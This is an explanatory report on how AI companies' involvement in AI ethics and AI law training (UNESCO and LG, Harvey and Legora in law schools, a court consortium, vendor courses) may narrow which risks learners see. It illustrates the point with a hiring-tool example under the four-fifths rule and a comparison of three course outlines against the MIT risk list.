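# How company involvement in AI ethics education affects which risks professionals learn to see

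## What does it mean for a course to narrow which risks people see?

AI ethics education teaches people about the harms AI can cause and what those who build, buy, regulate or judge it should do. Universities teach it to students of computing, law and philosophy. Employers, professional bodies and online platforms teach it to people already at work, usually together with AI law and often with a certificate at the end. Many of these learners will later decide whether a system goes into use, on what conditions, and whose complaints about it deserve an answer.

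Companies that build or sell AI now take part in some AI ethics teaching. Critics worry that their involvement narrows what learners treat as a risk. They fear that learners come to think of risk as a matter of legal compliance and of faults that a team can fix while still shipping the product, and stop noticing other harms. This causal claim is hard to test as stated, partly because "industry influence" can mean anything from a donated software licence to a syllabus the company wrote.

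### Degrees of involvement

Commercial support is money, software or services that a company gives to a course related to its business. In industry co-design, the company goes further and helps decide the course's aims, content, teachers or assessment.

The lightest form of company involvement is a donation that a university may spend as it likes. Money for a named course or teaching post gives the company a little more influence, because renewal depends on its goodwill even if nobody mentions content. Free software or computing credit shapes the exercises, since students practise on the donor's product with whatever fairness checks it includes. A company may also lend a lecturer, supply a case study, sit on an advisory board or draft a module. In the most extensive form, a company and a university or professional body jointly control the syllabus, the choice of teachers, the examination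 and the certificate.

Commercial support becomes industry co-design when the company gains a say in a decision. Outsiders cannot always tell when this has happened. For example, a donor with no formal role may still influence the course if its director calls them before changing the reading list.

Industry co-design isn't always suspect, either. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026), written by two researchers at the French research centre CEA-Saclay, presents a training framework for engineers, research ethics reviewers, policymakers and students. Part of its material came from AIOLIA, a European research project in which academic and industrial partners worked through six use cases and turned ethical requirements into practical measures. Companies therefore helped write what the trainees learn, and they brought realistic cases that would be hard to invent in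 a classroom.

Company involvement can create a conflict of interest, where a second interest, such as income from a sponsor, could unduly influence a professional judgement. A teacher with a conflict of interest may still teach impeccably, because the term describes the teacher's position and doesn't imply a lapse. Ethics washing is a separate accusation. It means using ethical language or institutions to look responsible or avoid regulation without changing conduct. A course might narrow its learners' view of risks even if everyone involved is sincere.

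### Framing

A course might narrow learners' problem framing, meaning their choice of what counts as the problem, who is responsible for it and which remedies to consider. Suppose an employer finds that its screening software turns away more women than men. A data scientist may blame the training data and ask for better data. An occupational psychologist may doubt that the software predicts anyone's performance and blame whoever bought it. Both may be right, but the data scientist's framing leads the employer to repair the software, while the psychologist's may lead it to cancel the contract.

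The two framings that matter most here are compliance and deployable risk. A compliance framing treats a risk as a question of whether the organisation has met a stated rule, standard or checklist. A deployable risk is one with a known remedy, such as an audit or a filter, that lets the product go ahead. The two often overlap, but not always. A chatbot that leaks customers' addresses is a deployable risk even if no law forbids the leak, because a filter can deal with it. A statute that bans a product outright raises a compliance question, but no remedy would let the product go ahead. Checking rules and fixing known faults prevents a good deal of harm, but the worry is that some learners won't recognise any other kind of risk.

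### A hiring tool that just passes

A tool that scores job applications and decides who gets an interview might select 150 of 500 applicants from one ethnic group (30%) and 120 of 500 from another (24%). The ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher is 0.80.

In the United States, 0.80 is the threshold in the "four-fifths rule", part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (1978), adopted with three other federal bodies. If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, federal agencies generally regard the gap as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a seemingly neutral procedure disproportionately excludes one group. The tool passes at exactly 0.80, but it would have failed if it had selected 119 people from the second group, which would have made the ratio 0.793.

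Under the Guidelines, a ratio of 0.80 or higher can still count as adverse impact if the gap is significant in both statistical and practical terms. In this example, if the tool favoured neither group, chance would produce a gap this large only about three times in a hundred. With 50 applicants in each group and the same two rates, chance would produce it about half the time. The ratio is 0.80 in both cases because it does not depend on the number of applicants. The EEOC's *Select Issues* (2023), its guidance on hiring software, described the test as "merely a rule of thumb" and suggested that employers ask vendors whether they had relied on it or on statistical significance. Students who learn only the 0.80 threshold therefore miss the part of the rule about significance.

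The rule's standing has since weakened. According to Mondaq's *EEOC Issues Directive to Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact*, the agency told its staff to close most pending investigations of this kind by 30 September 2025 and to send complainants letters that allow them to sue privately. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the Guidelines are unconstitutional, while noting that they were "still in effect today". (Title VII is the part of the 1964 Civil Rights Act that bans employment discrimination.) The opinion does not have the force of law, according to the law firm Crowell's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The federal personnel office, OPM, nonetheless removed the Guidelines from federal hiring regulations, though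 it kept the requirement that selection methods relate to the job.

The EEOC intends to follow by proposing to rescind the Guidelines, one of ten planned actions in a regulatory agenda summarised by the law firm Ogletree. The agenda does not change the law. Even if the Guidelines were rescinded, Title VII would remain in place, and rejected applicants could still bring their own suits under it.

Under a compliance framing, the person responsible for the tool would ask something like this:

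- Is each group's selection rate at least four-fifths of the highest?
- If so, is the gap still statistically significant?
- Does the employer keep records of the tool's effect on each group?
- If there is adverse impact, is there a study showing that the tool is valid, and did anyone look for an equally valid method with less impact?

These are good questions, and a company that could answer all of them would be ahead of one that had never asked them, but they leave a lot out.

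### What the checklist leaves unasked

Under the Guidelines, an employer can show in three ways that a tool measures something relevant to the job. Scores may correlate with performance at work, the test may consist of a representative sample of the work, or it may measure a trait that matters for doing the work well. But agencies do not usually expect an employer to validate the parts of a selection process that has no adverse impact as a whole. Software that ignored the applications and picked 27% of each group by lottery would have a ratio of 1.0, better than the original tool's, but it would measure nothing. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, regards relevance as the central question about any screening device under civil rights law. In Burrows (2026), *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, she asks whether it "actually measure[s] what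 the job requires".

The Justice Department's lawyers would make that question even easier to answer. On their reading, selection procedures are presumed to be job-related, and only a practice with no plausible connection to the job can create liability. They have serious reasons for this view. The Guidelines list 34 "essential" items of documentation for a study that correlates scores with performance, and the Office of Legal Counsel argues that such burdens push employers to balance hiring by race to stay out of court. Whoever is right about the Constitution, the episode shows a weakness in learning to identify risks by what the rules require. Someone who learned in 2023 to regard an unvalidated tool as a risk because the Guidelines demanded validation would have had much less reason to worry by the end of 2026, although the tool and the people it rejected were the same.

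The checklist also doesn't cover whether a rejected person can contest the result. Each of the 730 people the tool rejected saw only their own rejection and could not see the selection rates, which the employer holds. Burrows warns that such systems can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. This harm can affect members of either group, and comparing the groups will not reveal it.

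When many employers use the same hiring tool, the same applicants can be refused everywhere. Computer scientists call this pattern algorithmic monoculture, and no single employer's audit can detect it. Suppose an applicant from the second group applies for ten similar jobs. If the ten employers judge separately, and each selects 24% of such applicants, the chance that all ten refuse is about 6%. If they all use the same software with the same cut-off, they all make the same decision, and the chance is 76%. Real hiring falls somewhere between these extremes, but each employer could audit its own process and find the same ratio of 0.80 in both cases.

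The last omission is the question of whether to use the tool at all. An audit starts from the assumption that the employer will use it. If the ratio comes out at 0.79, the vendor can drop one of the inputs, retest and ship, so the risk is treated as something to fix before deployment. Structured interviews by trained staff or a shorter application form might serve the employer better, but someone has to think of comparing them with the tool. Under the Guidelines, employers who must validate a procedure have to investigate suitable alternatives, but that duty is part of the validity study, which an employer whose tool passes at 0.80 may never conduct.

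### Three claims that need separate evidence

The worry about company involvement contains three claims, and each could be true without the others. The content claim is that courses with industry co-design or commercial support cover different risks from other courses. Evidence for it comes from syllabuses, slides, reading lists and exam questions. The learning claim is that people leave those courses with a narrower picture of risk. To test it, a researcher could give learners the hiring case before and after a course, without prompts, and record whether anyone mentions contestability or monoculture. The practice claim is that learners later act differently. For example, the procurement lawyer might no longer ask the vendor for a validity study, or the engineer might no longer object to a launch. Evidence for this claim has to come from what people do at work.

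Evidence about a course's content is much the easiest to collect, but it cannot establish how the course affects learners' views or practice. Adults arrive with opinions and experience, they forget much of what they hear, and some will discount a lesson because they know who paid for it. A syllabus that never mentions contestability may leave a trade union lawyer's views unchanged. A narrower picture of risk also doesn't automatically change practice. A junior compliance officer who sees every problem with the hiring tool but has no authority to stop it may behave just like a colleague who sees none.

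A sponsor could also change practice without changing anyone's view of risk, if learners went on to buy the product they had trained on. Two courses with the same syllabus might still differ in what the teacher dwells on or passes over quickly. Compliance officers sign up for compliance courses, so if they later think mainly about compliance, the course may have had little to do with it. To tell whether the teaching caused a change, researchers need measurements from before it began or, better still, to choose at random who attends.

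Even a sound finding about a course's content needs a point of comparison, because every course leaves things out. Prégent and Grinbaum run three-hour sessions with half an hour of theory, ninety minutes of group exercises, and then a plenary discussion. They ask participants to concentrate on the most serious issues, and the groups discuss conflicts between ethical requirements only if time remains. They respond to critics' objection that checklists encourage a "tick-box" approach by using group debate and a checklist that they describe as deliberately incomplete, but the three-hour format still limits what they can cover.

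The habits of academic disciplines also narrow courses. *AI Governance in Higher Education* (Weuts, Bleher et al., 2025) describes a common pattern in which engineering students focus on building systems, law students on regulatory compliance and social science students on social effects, with little exchange between them. A law student can therefore learn to see AI risks as compliance problems from a professor with no ties to a company sponsor.

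Testing for this narrowing requires comparing courses that have company involvement with courses that don't, matched as closely as possible for audience, length and date. Suppose that eight in ten sponsored courses never ask whether an employer should use a hiring tool at all. If eight in ten unsponsored courses for the same kind of learner also skip the question, sponsorship doesn't explain the omission, but if only three in ten do, the difference needs explaining.

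Comparing sponsored with unsponsored courses may understate the effect of company involvement, because an unsponsored course may still use a company's free software or a textbook by a company's consultant. Company involvement may also broaden a course, because a vendor's engineers have seen failures that academics have not had the chance to study. Weuts and colleagues include industry professionals among the people they would consult on a curriculum, alongside students, educators, policymakers and affected communities. They also report that the field lacks robust evidence about which ways of teaching AI ethics work. For some learners, the alternative to a free vendor course is no course. Even a narrow lesson on the four-fifths rule would teach a recruiter who had never heard of adverse impact to look for one more risk.

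## How much say do companies have in AI ethics and AI law training today?

In late 2026, the main arrangements for AI ethics and AI law training differ in who pays, who writes the material, who picks the teachers, who certifies the learners and what the company hopes to sell them. Companies and their partners publish very little about the money, though they publish a good deal about the authors and teachers.

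### A UNESCO course that LG helped to lead

LG AI Research, the AI laboratory of the South Korean conglomerate LG, launched a free online course on AI ethics with UNESCO on 20 July 2026, The Korea Herald reported. The course has ten modules, takes about nine hours and is available in 11 languages, according to Coursera, which hosts it.

*LG and UNESCO Globally Launch the Global MOOC on Ethics of AI*, LG AI Research's launch announcement, describes the company and UNESCO as jointly leading every stage of the course, from initial planning through curriculum design to content development. LG therefore had a part in deciding what the course was for, which makes this a strong form of industry co-design. However, the curriculum follows UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which the agency's 193 member states adopted in 2021, before LG and UNESCO signed their agreement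 at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024.

Outside scholars developed and presented the modules. Their institutions include Carnegie Mellon University, an ethics centre at Stanford, the Oxford Internet Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Digital Today, a Korean technology news outlet, reported after a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that LG AI Research had selected ten experts from about 450 applicants in 39 countries. If that is accurate, a company picked the teachers for a UN agency's course, but LG describes the work as joint throughout, so UNESCO may have shared in the choice. Neither account includes the selection criteria. These matter because, with about 45 applicants per place, whoever chose could probably have filled the course several times over with qualified people of quite different views.

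LG AI Research also runs an advisory group of 15 scholars from institutions including Harvard, the University of Pretoria, the Mozilla Foundation and COMEST, UNESCO's commission on the ethics of science and technology. LG has not explained whether these advisers only comment on drafts or must approve each module, which would let them stop a sponsor from steering it.

The announcement also credits practitioners from "regional organizations", such as AFRIA in Africa and the Asia Internet Coalition in Singapore. On its website, the Asia Internet Coalition describes itself as a trade association that represents only the big global internet companies in public policy debates. Its members include Google, Meta and X, and it urged Malaysia in an open letter to pause a plan to license social media services, according to the South China Morning Post's *Google, Meta, X urge Malaysia’s Anwar to pause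 ‘unworkable’ social media licensing*. Someone who deals with regulators across Asia may have a lot to teach policymakers about how rules work in practice. Still, some of the policymakers taking the course will regulate the coalition's members, and they could easily take a "regional organization" for a civic group rather than those companies' lobby group.

Companies could also enter the course through its case studies. In 2025 the partners invited governments, companies, research institutes and civil society groups to submit examples of ethical AI, in a call that LG AI Research published as *Your AI ethics shape the future of AI*. They wanted governance policies that organisations had successfully adopted, tools that embody values such as transparency, and collaborations between different kinds of organisation. The best entries would go into the course, and UNESCO's networks would publicise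 them. An organisation that had cancelled an AI project on ethical grounds could have applied, but the call gave it less encouragement than a firm with a good audit tool. These criteria would have favoured risks that deployable tools or policies can address, even if LG had taken no part in judging the entries.

LG also shared its working methods with the project, Digital Today reported, including an ethics impact assessment it developed in-house and AI agents that check data for compliance. LG has a direct interest in how people judge such methods, because it develops the large AI model EXAONE and tests its safety with its own risk classification system. The course's intended learners include developers, who may choose between EXAONE and its rivals, and policymakers, whose rules apply to all these models. The course is free, and LG did not disclose in its announcement what it cost or how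 the partners split the bill.

The Coursera page for UNESCO's *Global MOOC on the Ethics of AI* showed 7,999 enrolments on 11 August 2026, three weeks after the launch. By 25 August, UNESCO's Coursera profile showed 13,516 learners, an increase of nearly 400 a day. Enrolling takes a few clicks, so these figures are an upper limit on the number of people who have studied the material. Learners complete two assignments and can earn a certificate to display on LinkedIn. The course page lists UNESCO as the institution offering the course and names LG only in the instructor field ("UNESCO - LG AI Research"). An employer who sees the certificate may well assume that UNESCO produced the course alone.

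In the second half of 2026, LG AI Research and the Korean National Commission for UNESCO plan to pilot training for AI developers and researchers in Korea, with case studies and hands-on exercises. If the pilot goes well, they will extend it in 2027 to between five and ten regional universities. Ethics teachers at those universities may find a course with UNESCO's authority behind it harder to argue with than a vendor's own product.

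### Free software for law schools

In law, the companies' way in has been software. Harvey, an American company that started in 2022, sells law firms and corporate legal departments an AI platform that carries out tasks, analyses documents and does research. In August 2025 it opened a programme for law schools with six American universities, including Stanford, New York University and Notre Dame, all of which had already spent a year piloting the platform. According to Law360's *Legal AI Co. Harvey Partners With Six Law Schools*, the company offered them its software and support for the "co-creation" of AI curricula. (Law360 has an indirect interest here, since its parent company, LexisNexis, has an alliance with Harvey.)

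Harvey's programme had 18 schools by November 2025, and the company later put the number at more than 40. By October 2026 the programme had over 100, including Oxford, according to Karpmyr's *Harvey* (2026) in the Swedish legal newspaper Dagens Juridik. Investors valued the company at $5 billion when the programme began and at $15.5 billion in a later funding round, which Law360 covered in *Legal AI Co. Harvey Raises $550M, Hitting $15.5B Valuation*.

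How much say Harvey gets depends on the school. At Villanova, second- and third-year students and all faculty can use the platform, but teachers choose how to use it, and a working group of faculty and staff decides how AI fits into the curriculum, according to Villanova Law (2025). At Penn State Dickinson Law, the library runs its own training on the platform, and its staff warn users that the software can invent things "even in a closed system", as the school reported when it joined. Both schools get the product free and keep control of the teaching, which is close to pure commercial support.

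At other schools, the company is more closely involved in the curriculum. Boston University's law school expects the partnership to support its efforts in "building course content and an overall curriculum". In King's College London's announcement, Harvey's chief business officer promised to work with faculty on student workshops, joint projects and "curriculum embeds". An embed could be a single exercise on contract review or a recurring part of several courses, so the phrase alone does not show whether the arrangement is industry co-design. *Harvey Launches Law School Alliance With Top Universities* describes faculty, students and administrators developing lesson content with the company, and notes that the structure varies by school.

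Harvey has also written its own course for law students. Those who finish it earn a certificate, which Harvey promotes as a way to show employers that they have practised with AI workflows common in the legal industry. BU Law was developing its own certificate in AI for legal practice when it joined the programme. The two certificates may look alike on a CV, even though a software vendor, not a law school, is responsible for Harvey's.

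Legora, Harvey's main European-founded rival, started a similar scheme in March 2026 with nine American law schools. The schools receive the commercial version of its platform, training for teachers and help developing the curriculum. In *Legora launches Legal AI Scholars Program with nine US law schools*, the analyst Neil Cameron calls the programme "a customer acquisition strategy that doubles as a legitimacy signal". He expects students who learn on Legora to argue for it inside the firms that hire them.

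In the early 1980s Cameron helped put the research service LexisNexis into British law schools, and he still thinks students should use professional tools before they qualify. But he considers a graduate who is fluent in Legora but cannot question its output more dangerous than one who never used it. The companies do not dispute the need for such judgement, and the deans who welcomed them mention using AI "ethically" in almost every announcement. But most of what Harvey has said about the content of its curricula concerns writing better prompts and preparing documents faster. Much of this training therefore teaches the use of AI, with some ethics added, which matters when comparing it with a course on AI law.

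Competition gives the schools some protection. At least six of Legora's nine founding schools, including Stanford, UCLA and Boston University, also joined Harvey's programme. King's College London and BPP, a British law school, work with both companies. A school with two suppliers can compare their products in class and drop either one, so neither has much power over the reading list. But both companies gain if students take it for granted that a law firm should use this kind of software, and having two vendors in the classroom does nothing to make students question that.

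### Training for judges and court staff

Judges in the United States can learn about AI from a consortium co-led by a company that sells to them. The National Center for State Courts, a non-profit that the country's chief justices set up in 1971 to help state courts, formed the consortium in June 2024 with the Thomson Reuters Institute. The institute belongs to Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw and sells information and software to lawyers, companies and governments.

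According to the partnership's announcement (Thomson Reuters, 2024), the head of the institute and the president of the National Center became co-chairs. The eight other initial members included three sitting judges, a law school dean and the chair of a large law firm. One of these ten members came from Thomson Reuters, and that person was a co-chair. Academics, legal scholars and technologists staff four working groups, on governance and ethics, workforce readiness, rules and practices, and access to justice. The consortium promised courses for judges on how AI works, the ethical issues it raises and how it "can enhance court efficiency".

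Its main teaching product is AI Literacy for Courts, a free programme with more than 20 videos, webinars, reports and guidance documents. The workforce group wrote it, with separate paths for judges, administrators, staff attorneys, court reporters, clerks and interpreters, according to the State Justice Institute's *AI Literacy Curriculum Assists Judges, Court Personnel in Implementing AI Responsibly*. The practical applications it covers include legal research and document review, for which Thomson Reuters sells AI tools.

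The courts benefit from this. Judges have had to deal with fabricated citations and suspected deepfakes, often with no technical staff. The consortium has kept its material current, updating its guidance on AI-generated evidence in September 2026 with a webinar and "bench cards", short reference sheets for judges to use during hearings. Thomson Reuters has no evident stake in how a judge rules on a deepfake, so this part of the teaching raises little concern.

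Other parts of the work relate more closely to the company's business. NCSC's page about the consortium features a policy paper that calls on state supreme courts and bar associations to modernise the rules on unauthorised practice of law, which restrict who may give legal advice. Loosening those rules could help people who cannot afford a lawyer, but it could also enlarge the market for legal AI products. The consortium, with a legal technology company as co-chair, both teaches judges about AI and recommends AI policy to the courts, which is a conflict of interest whatever the paper's merits. The 2024 announcement does not cover who pays for the consortium.

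### Courses that companies write themselves, and certificates

AI companies control the courses they publish under their own names. Google's *Introduction to Responsible AI* presents Google's AI principles and explains how the company applies them to its products. Microsoft does much the same with its own principles in free modules on its training site. Both companies sell cloud services to the developers and managers who take these lessons. Learners at least know whose view they are getting, which may not be true of those who encounter the Asia Internet Coalition in a UNESCO course.

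Outsiders sometimes take part even in company-run courses. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released a free course called *AI Fluency*, which it developed with two academics, Rick Dakan of Ringling College of Art and Design and Joseph Feller of University College Cork. This reverses the roles in co-design, because the professors contribute to a company course on a platform the company owns. Learners cannot tell from the lessons which side had the final say on any given topic.

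OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has the largest certification plans. In September 2025 it announced that it would certify ten million Americans in AI skills by 2030 and build a platform to match workers with employers. OpenAI would then teach, test and certify AI skills and introduce certificate holders to employers, while selling the software those skills depend on. Its target is more than 700 times the number of learners that UNESCO's course had in August 2026, though OpenAI may not meet it.

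The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a membership body, does not fit this pattern. Since 2024 it has offered the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional certificate for people who manage AI risk and compliance inside organisations. The IAPP writes the syllabus and issues the credential, and candidates or their employers pay for the exam. It has no AI model to promote, though technology vendors do sponsor its conferences. Because it sells training and exams, it benefits when governance work grows, and new rules tend to bring it customers. A professional body could therefore encourage a compliance framing for its own reasons, without any AI company asking it to.

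| Arrangement | Who pays | Who writes | Who picks the teachers | Who certifies | What the organiser sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO and LG course | Free to learners; the partners' shares undisclosed | Outside scholars, under joint UNESCO and LG leadership | LG, by Digital Today's account | UNESCO offers the certificate course on Coursera | LG develops AI models |
| Harvey and Legora in law schools | The company gives the software; the school employs the staff | Faculty, with varying help from the company | The school | The school; Harvey for its own course | AI software for lawyers |
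| Court consortium | Free to court staff; the partners' shares undisclosed | Working groups of academics, lawyers and technologists | The consortium | No certificate announced | Thomson Reuters sells legal research and software |
| Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI courses | Mostly the company | The company, sometimes with academics | The company | The company | The AI products that learners go on to use |
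| IAPP certificate | The candidate or employer | The IAPP | The IAPP and its training partners | The IAPP | Training, exams and membership |

### Where the demand comes from

Law students mostly want this training because they expect employers to want it. Karpmyr reports a prediction by Keith Enright, Harvey's chief strategy officer, that graduates of some schools will arrive ready to work with AI while others need months to catch up, and that firms will recruit accordingly. In another announcement, Harvey quoted its chief business officer as saying that its largest law firm customers are "eager to see students learning" such tools. Enright's forecast may be right, but he profits if deans believe it, and the firms he has in mind have already bought Harvey's product. In Law360's 2025 survey, 5% of attorneys used Harvey at work. That figure is old for this market, but it shows how early the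 first schools signed up.

Courts have different reasons. They are short of staff, and the National Center presents AI as one way to cope with rising workloads. Judges also can't avoid AI, because lawyers bring it into their courtrooms.

The law is part of the pressure on employers in Europe to train their staff in AI. Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, covers providers (organisations that develop AI systems) and deployers (organisations that use them). The European Commission's *AI Literacy* explained that, under the article's original wording, they had to take measures to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. The duty applies to organisations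 of any size and in any sector, so a small firm whose staff use a chatbot has to think about training.

The EU weakened this duty in 2026. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed removing the obligation on companies and asking itself and the member states to encourage literacy instead. The European Parliament rejected that in March 2026 and suggested a duty to "support" literacy. That wording survived almost unchanged, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), an account of the negotiations by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The resulting Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 entered into force on 27 July, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS (2026).

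The law firm Covington had noted that national authorities were due to start supervising the AI literacy duty on 3 August 2026, but the wording changed before they could enforce it. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI for them. They must consider each person's knowledge and the people on whom they use the system, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a specific level. The IAPP describes the requirements as "softened". The Commission must publish practical examples of compliance, and the board of national authorities must adopt recommendations with common objectives.

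Employers do not need a certificate, a standard course or an AI officer to meet AI literacy requirements, according to *AI literacy* by the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's federal network regulator. They can train people internally or send them elsewhere. The regulator recommends recording the type, content and length of the training and who took part, because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, especially if it leads to harm. It also points employers to free courses from public bodies and non-commercial providers, so a vendor's course is not the only cheap option.

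These rules make certificates attractive but don't require them. An employer can get proof of training from a free online course in an afternoon, and Article 4 doesn't restrict who writes the course or what they sell. The employer may reasonably choose its software supplier's course, because it covers the tool the staff use and the duty is tied to the context of use.

Nobody has to show what staff learned, so employers have little reason to pay more for a course that teaches staff to recognise harms outside the supplier's list. The think tank interface argues for matching the depth of AI literacy to a worker's role and finding a way to measure it. Its framework sorts jobs by how much people work with AI and how serious the consequences are. Under such a scheme, a recruiter who relies on a scoring tool would need to know more than a colleague who drafts emails with a chatbot, and an employer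 could check whether a course had taught staff what their jobs require.

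## Which risks do these courses cover, and which do they leave out?

Most courses publish some kind of outline, which allows a rough test of the content claim, that company involvement changes which risks a course covers. The test needs a list of risks that doesn't come from any one course provider. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* provides a public database of more than 1,700 risks drawn from 74 frameworks. The initiative sorts them into seven domains and 24 subdomains, each with a short definition, and suggests curriculum development as one use of the database.

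### Three outlines and 24 risks

The course that UNESCO and LG co-lead is a strong case of industry co-design, and each of its ten modules has a short public description. *AI, Justice, and the Rule of Law* is a comparable course without a company, which UNESCO developed with Oxford's law faculty, school of government and business school. UNESCO paid for it with support from the European Union, according to *UNESCO and University of Oxford launch a free global course on AI* (2026), a reprint of the launch notice by SUFE, a Shanghai university. Oxford belongs to a law school programme run by the AI company Harvey, but the published accounts of this course list no AI company as a participant. IBM wrote *AI Ethics* (2025) alone for IBM SkillsBuild, its free training platform. The course is also available to staff of Britain's National Health Service (NHS) on their Learning Hub, with a list of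 19 learning outcomes.

In the table, "named" means that the public description mentions the harm or the value it damages, so the word "privacy" counts as naming loss of privacy. "Possible" means that the wording is broad enough to include the harm but doesn't mention it. The marks for the Oxford course draw on the launch notice and three other accounts: *Faculty of Law co-creates new online course on AI* by the Oxford Faculty of Law, *Course on AI, Justice, and the Rule of Law* by Pingen (2026), and one by Exeter College (2026), the Oxford college of one of the course's two academic directors.

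| Risk in the MIT list | UNESCO and LG | UNESCO and Oxford | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Unfair discrimination | Named | Named | Named |
| 1.2 Exposure to toxic content | – | – | – |
| 1.3 Unequal performance across groups | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| 2.1 Loss of privacy | Named | – | Named |
| 2.2 Security weaknesses and attacks | – | – | Named |
| 3.1 False or misleading information | – | Possible | – |
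| 3.2 Pollution of the information ecosystem | – | – | – |
| 4.1 Disinformation and surveillance at scale | – | – | – |
| 4.2 Fraud and targeted manipulation | – | Possible | – |
| 4.3 Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | – | – | – |
| 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | Possible | Named | – |
| 5.2 Loss of human agency | Named | Named | – |
| 6.1 Concentration of power | – | – | – |
| 6.2 Inequality and worse jobs | Named | – | – |
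| 6.3 Devaluation of human effort | Possible | – | – |
| 6.4 Competitive races between developers | – | – | – |
| 6.5 Governance failure | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| 6.6 Environmental harm | Named | – | – |
| 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals | – | – | – |
| 7.2 Dangerous capabilities | – | – | – |
| 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | Named | Possible | Named |
| 7.4 Lack of transparency | Named | Named | Named |
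| 7.5 AI welfare and rights | – | – | – |
| 7.6 Risks from many AI systems interacting | – | – | – |
| **Named** | **7** | **4** | **5** |
| **Named or possible** | **11** | **9** | **7** |

Some of these marks are debatable. All three courses get a "possible" for governance failure because they teach governance, though none of the outlines mentions governance failing. The LG course gets a "possible" for overreliance because its module on design deals with human relationships, which the MIT definition includes. The Oxford course deals with AI-driven harms to women, which could include sexual deepfakes, and the MIT list places those under fraud and targeted manipulation. A stricter or more generous reader could change a mark or two, and one change would be enough to bring the Oxford course level with IBM's.

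### The course that LG helped to lead covers the most

By these counts, the two courses with company involvement name more risks than the one without, and the LG course names the most.

The modules on the environment and on work are the best evidence against the simple worry that companies keep awkward topics out of the courses they help make. UNESCO says one covers AI's environmental impact across its whole life cycle, and the other covers AI's effects on human autonomy, meaningful work and wellbeing in the workplace. Both topics are awkward for LG, which trains large models and sells AI to employers, but it agreed to teach them. UNESCO probably deserves more of the credit, though, because the curriculum follows its Recommendation, which already had chapters on the environment and labour.

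The Oxford course's low count probably reflects its audience. It teaches judges and other legal professionals to make decisions such as whether to admit AI-generated evidence and how far to rely on a decision-support tool, and the electricity use of data centres has little to do with those decisions. UNESCO's *MOOC on Artificial Intelligence and the Rule of Law* (2022), an earlier course for justice systems, has six themes, of which only algorithmic bias corresponds directly to a risk on the MIT list. A simple count favours broad courses over specialised ones, even if the specialised course teaches its few risks far better.

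IBM's outline lists five risks: discrimination, loss of privacy, attacks, lack of robustness and lack of transparency. An engineer can at least partly address the usual forms of each with a known technique, such as rebalancing the data, anonymising records or adding an explanation tool. Two of the four risks in the Oxford course concern the people who use AI. Judges might trust a system too much, or let it replace their own decision when it should only assist them. A software update can't fully fix either problem, because each depends on what the judge does.

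An NHS nurse or hospital manager who completes IBM's course should be able to describe differential privacy, a method that adds random noise to data or results so that they reveal little about any one person. Few of them will ever apply it, but many more will have to decide whether to believe an AI tool's output about a patient. None of the course's 19 learning outcomes concerns overreliance or false information. The outline suits someone who builds AI systems better than someone who uses them. This could be because of commercial interest, or because a general course ended up on a hospital training site.

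The LG course also treats its broader topics mainly as things for an organisation to manage. The environmental module teaches learners to find "hotspots", weigh trade-offs and apply frameworks for sustainable practice. The module on work teaches them to design systems that support human agency and to promote responsible adoption. Neither module's description mentions job losses, or that a project's energy use might be a reason to cancel it. A learner could therefore study environmental harm for an hour and come away seeing it as a risk to manage while a project goes ahead.

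However, this framing also appears in the course with no company involved. Three of the ten LG descriptions present protecting people as something to balance with innovation, and the accounts of the Oxford course do much the same. Pingen reports that the Oxford course covers how courts could introduce new technology without undermining the rule of law. The course also has its own checklist for scrutinising AI systems and their outputs, so universities and UN agencies can turn a risk into a list of questions without a company's help.

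### What none of the outlines names

Ten of the 24 risks are missing from all three outlines, even on the generous reading. One is concentration of power, in which a few organisations with powerful AI could gain wealth and control at everyone else's expense. Another is competitive races, in which developers release unsafe systems for fear of falling behind. LG and IBM both develop large AI models, so a course that examined either risk would have to examine companies like them. But the same risks are missing from the accounts of the Oxford course, and no such company helped to write that course.

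Weapons and other military uses are absent too. This is harder to understand in a general AI ethics course for policymakers than in a course for judges, though UNESCO's remit is education, science and culture, and other UN bodies deal with arms. None of the ten module descriptions in the LG course mentions misinformation, although UNESCO works on media and information and its Recommendation has a chapter on the subject. The remaining gaps include AI systems that pursue their own goals, dangerous capabilities and the welfare of AI systems. Commercial interest is unlikely to explain the omission of AI welfare, which most short courses would leave out anyway.

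The table omits the decision not to build or buy a system, because the MIT list contains only risks and this is a response to them. A course could cover all 24 subdomains without discussing whether the employer in the hiring example should use a scoring tool. The list also has no subdomain that covers algorithmic monoculture. The counts weight all risks equally, though a recruiter needs to understand discrimination much more than AI welfare.

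The LG course's module on proportionality may discuss when to refuse to build an AI system. UNESCO's Recommendation states, for example, that AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. But the module's public description is about assessing, managing and mitigating risks while "enabling innovation", and a learner couldn't tell from it that stopping a project is an option.

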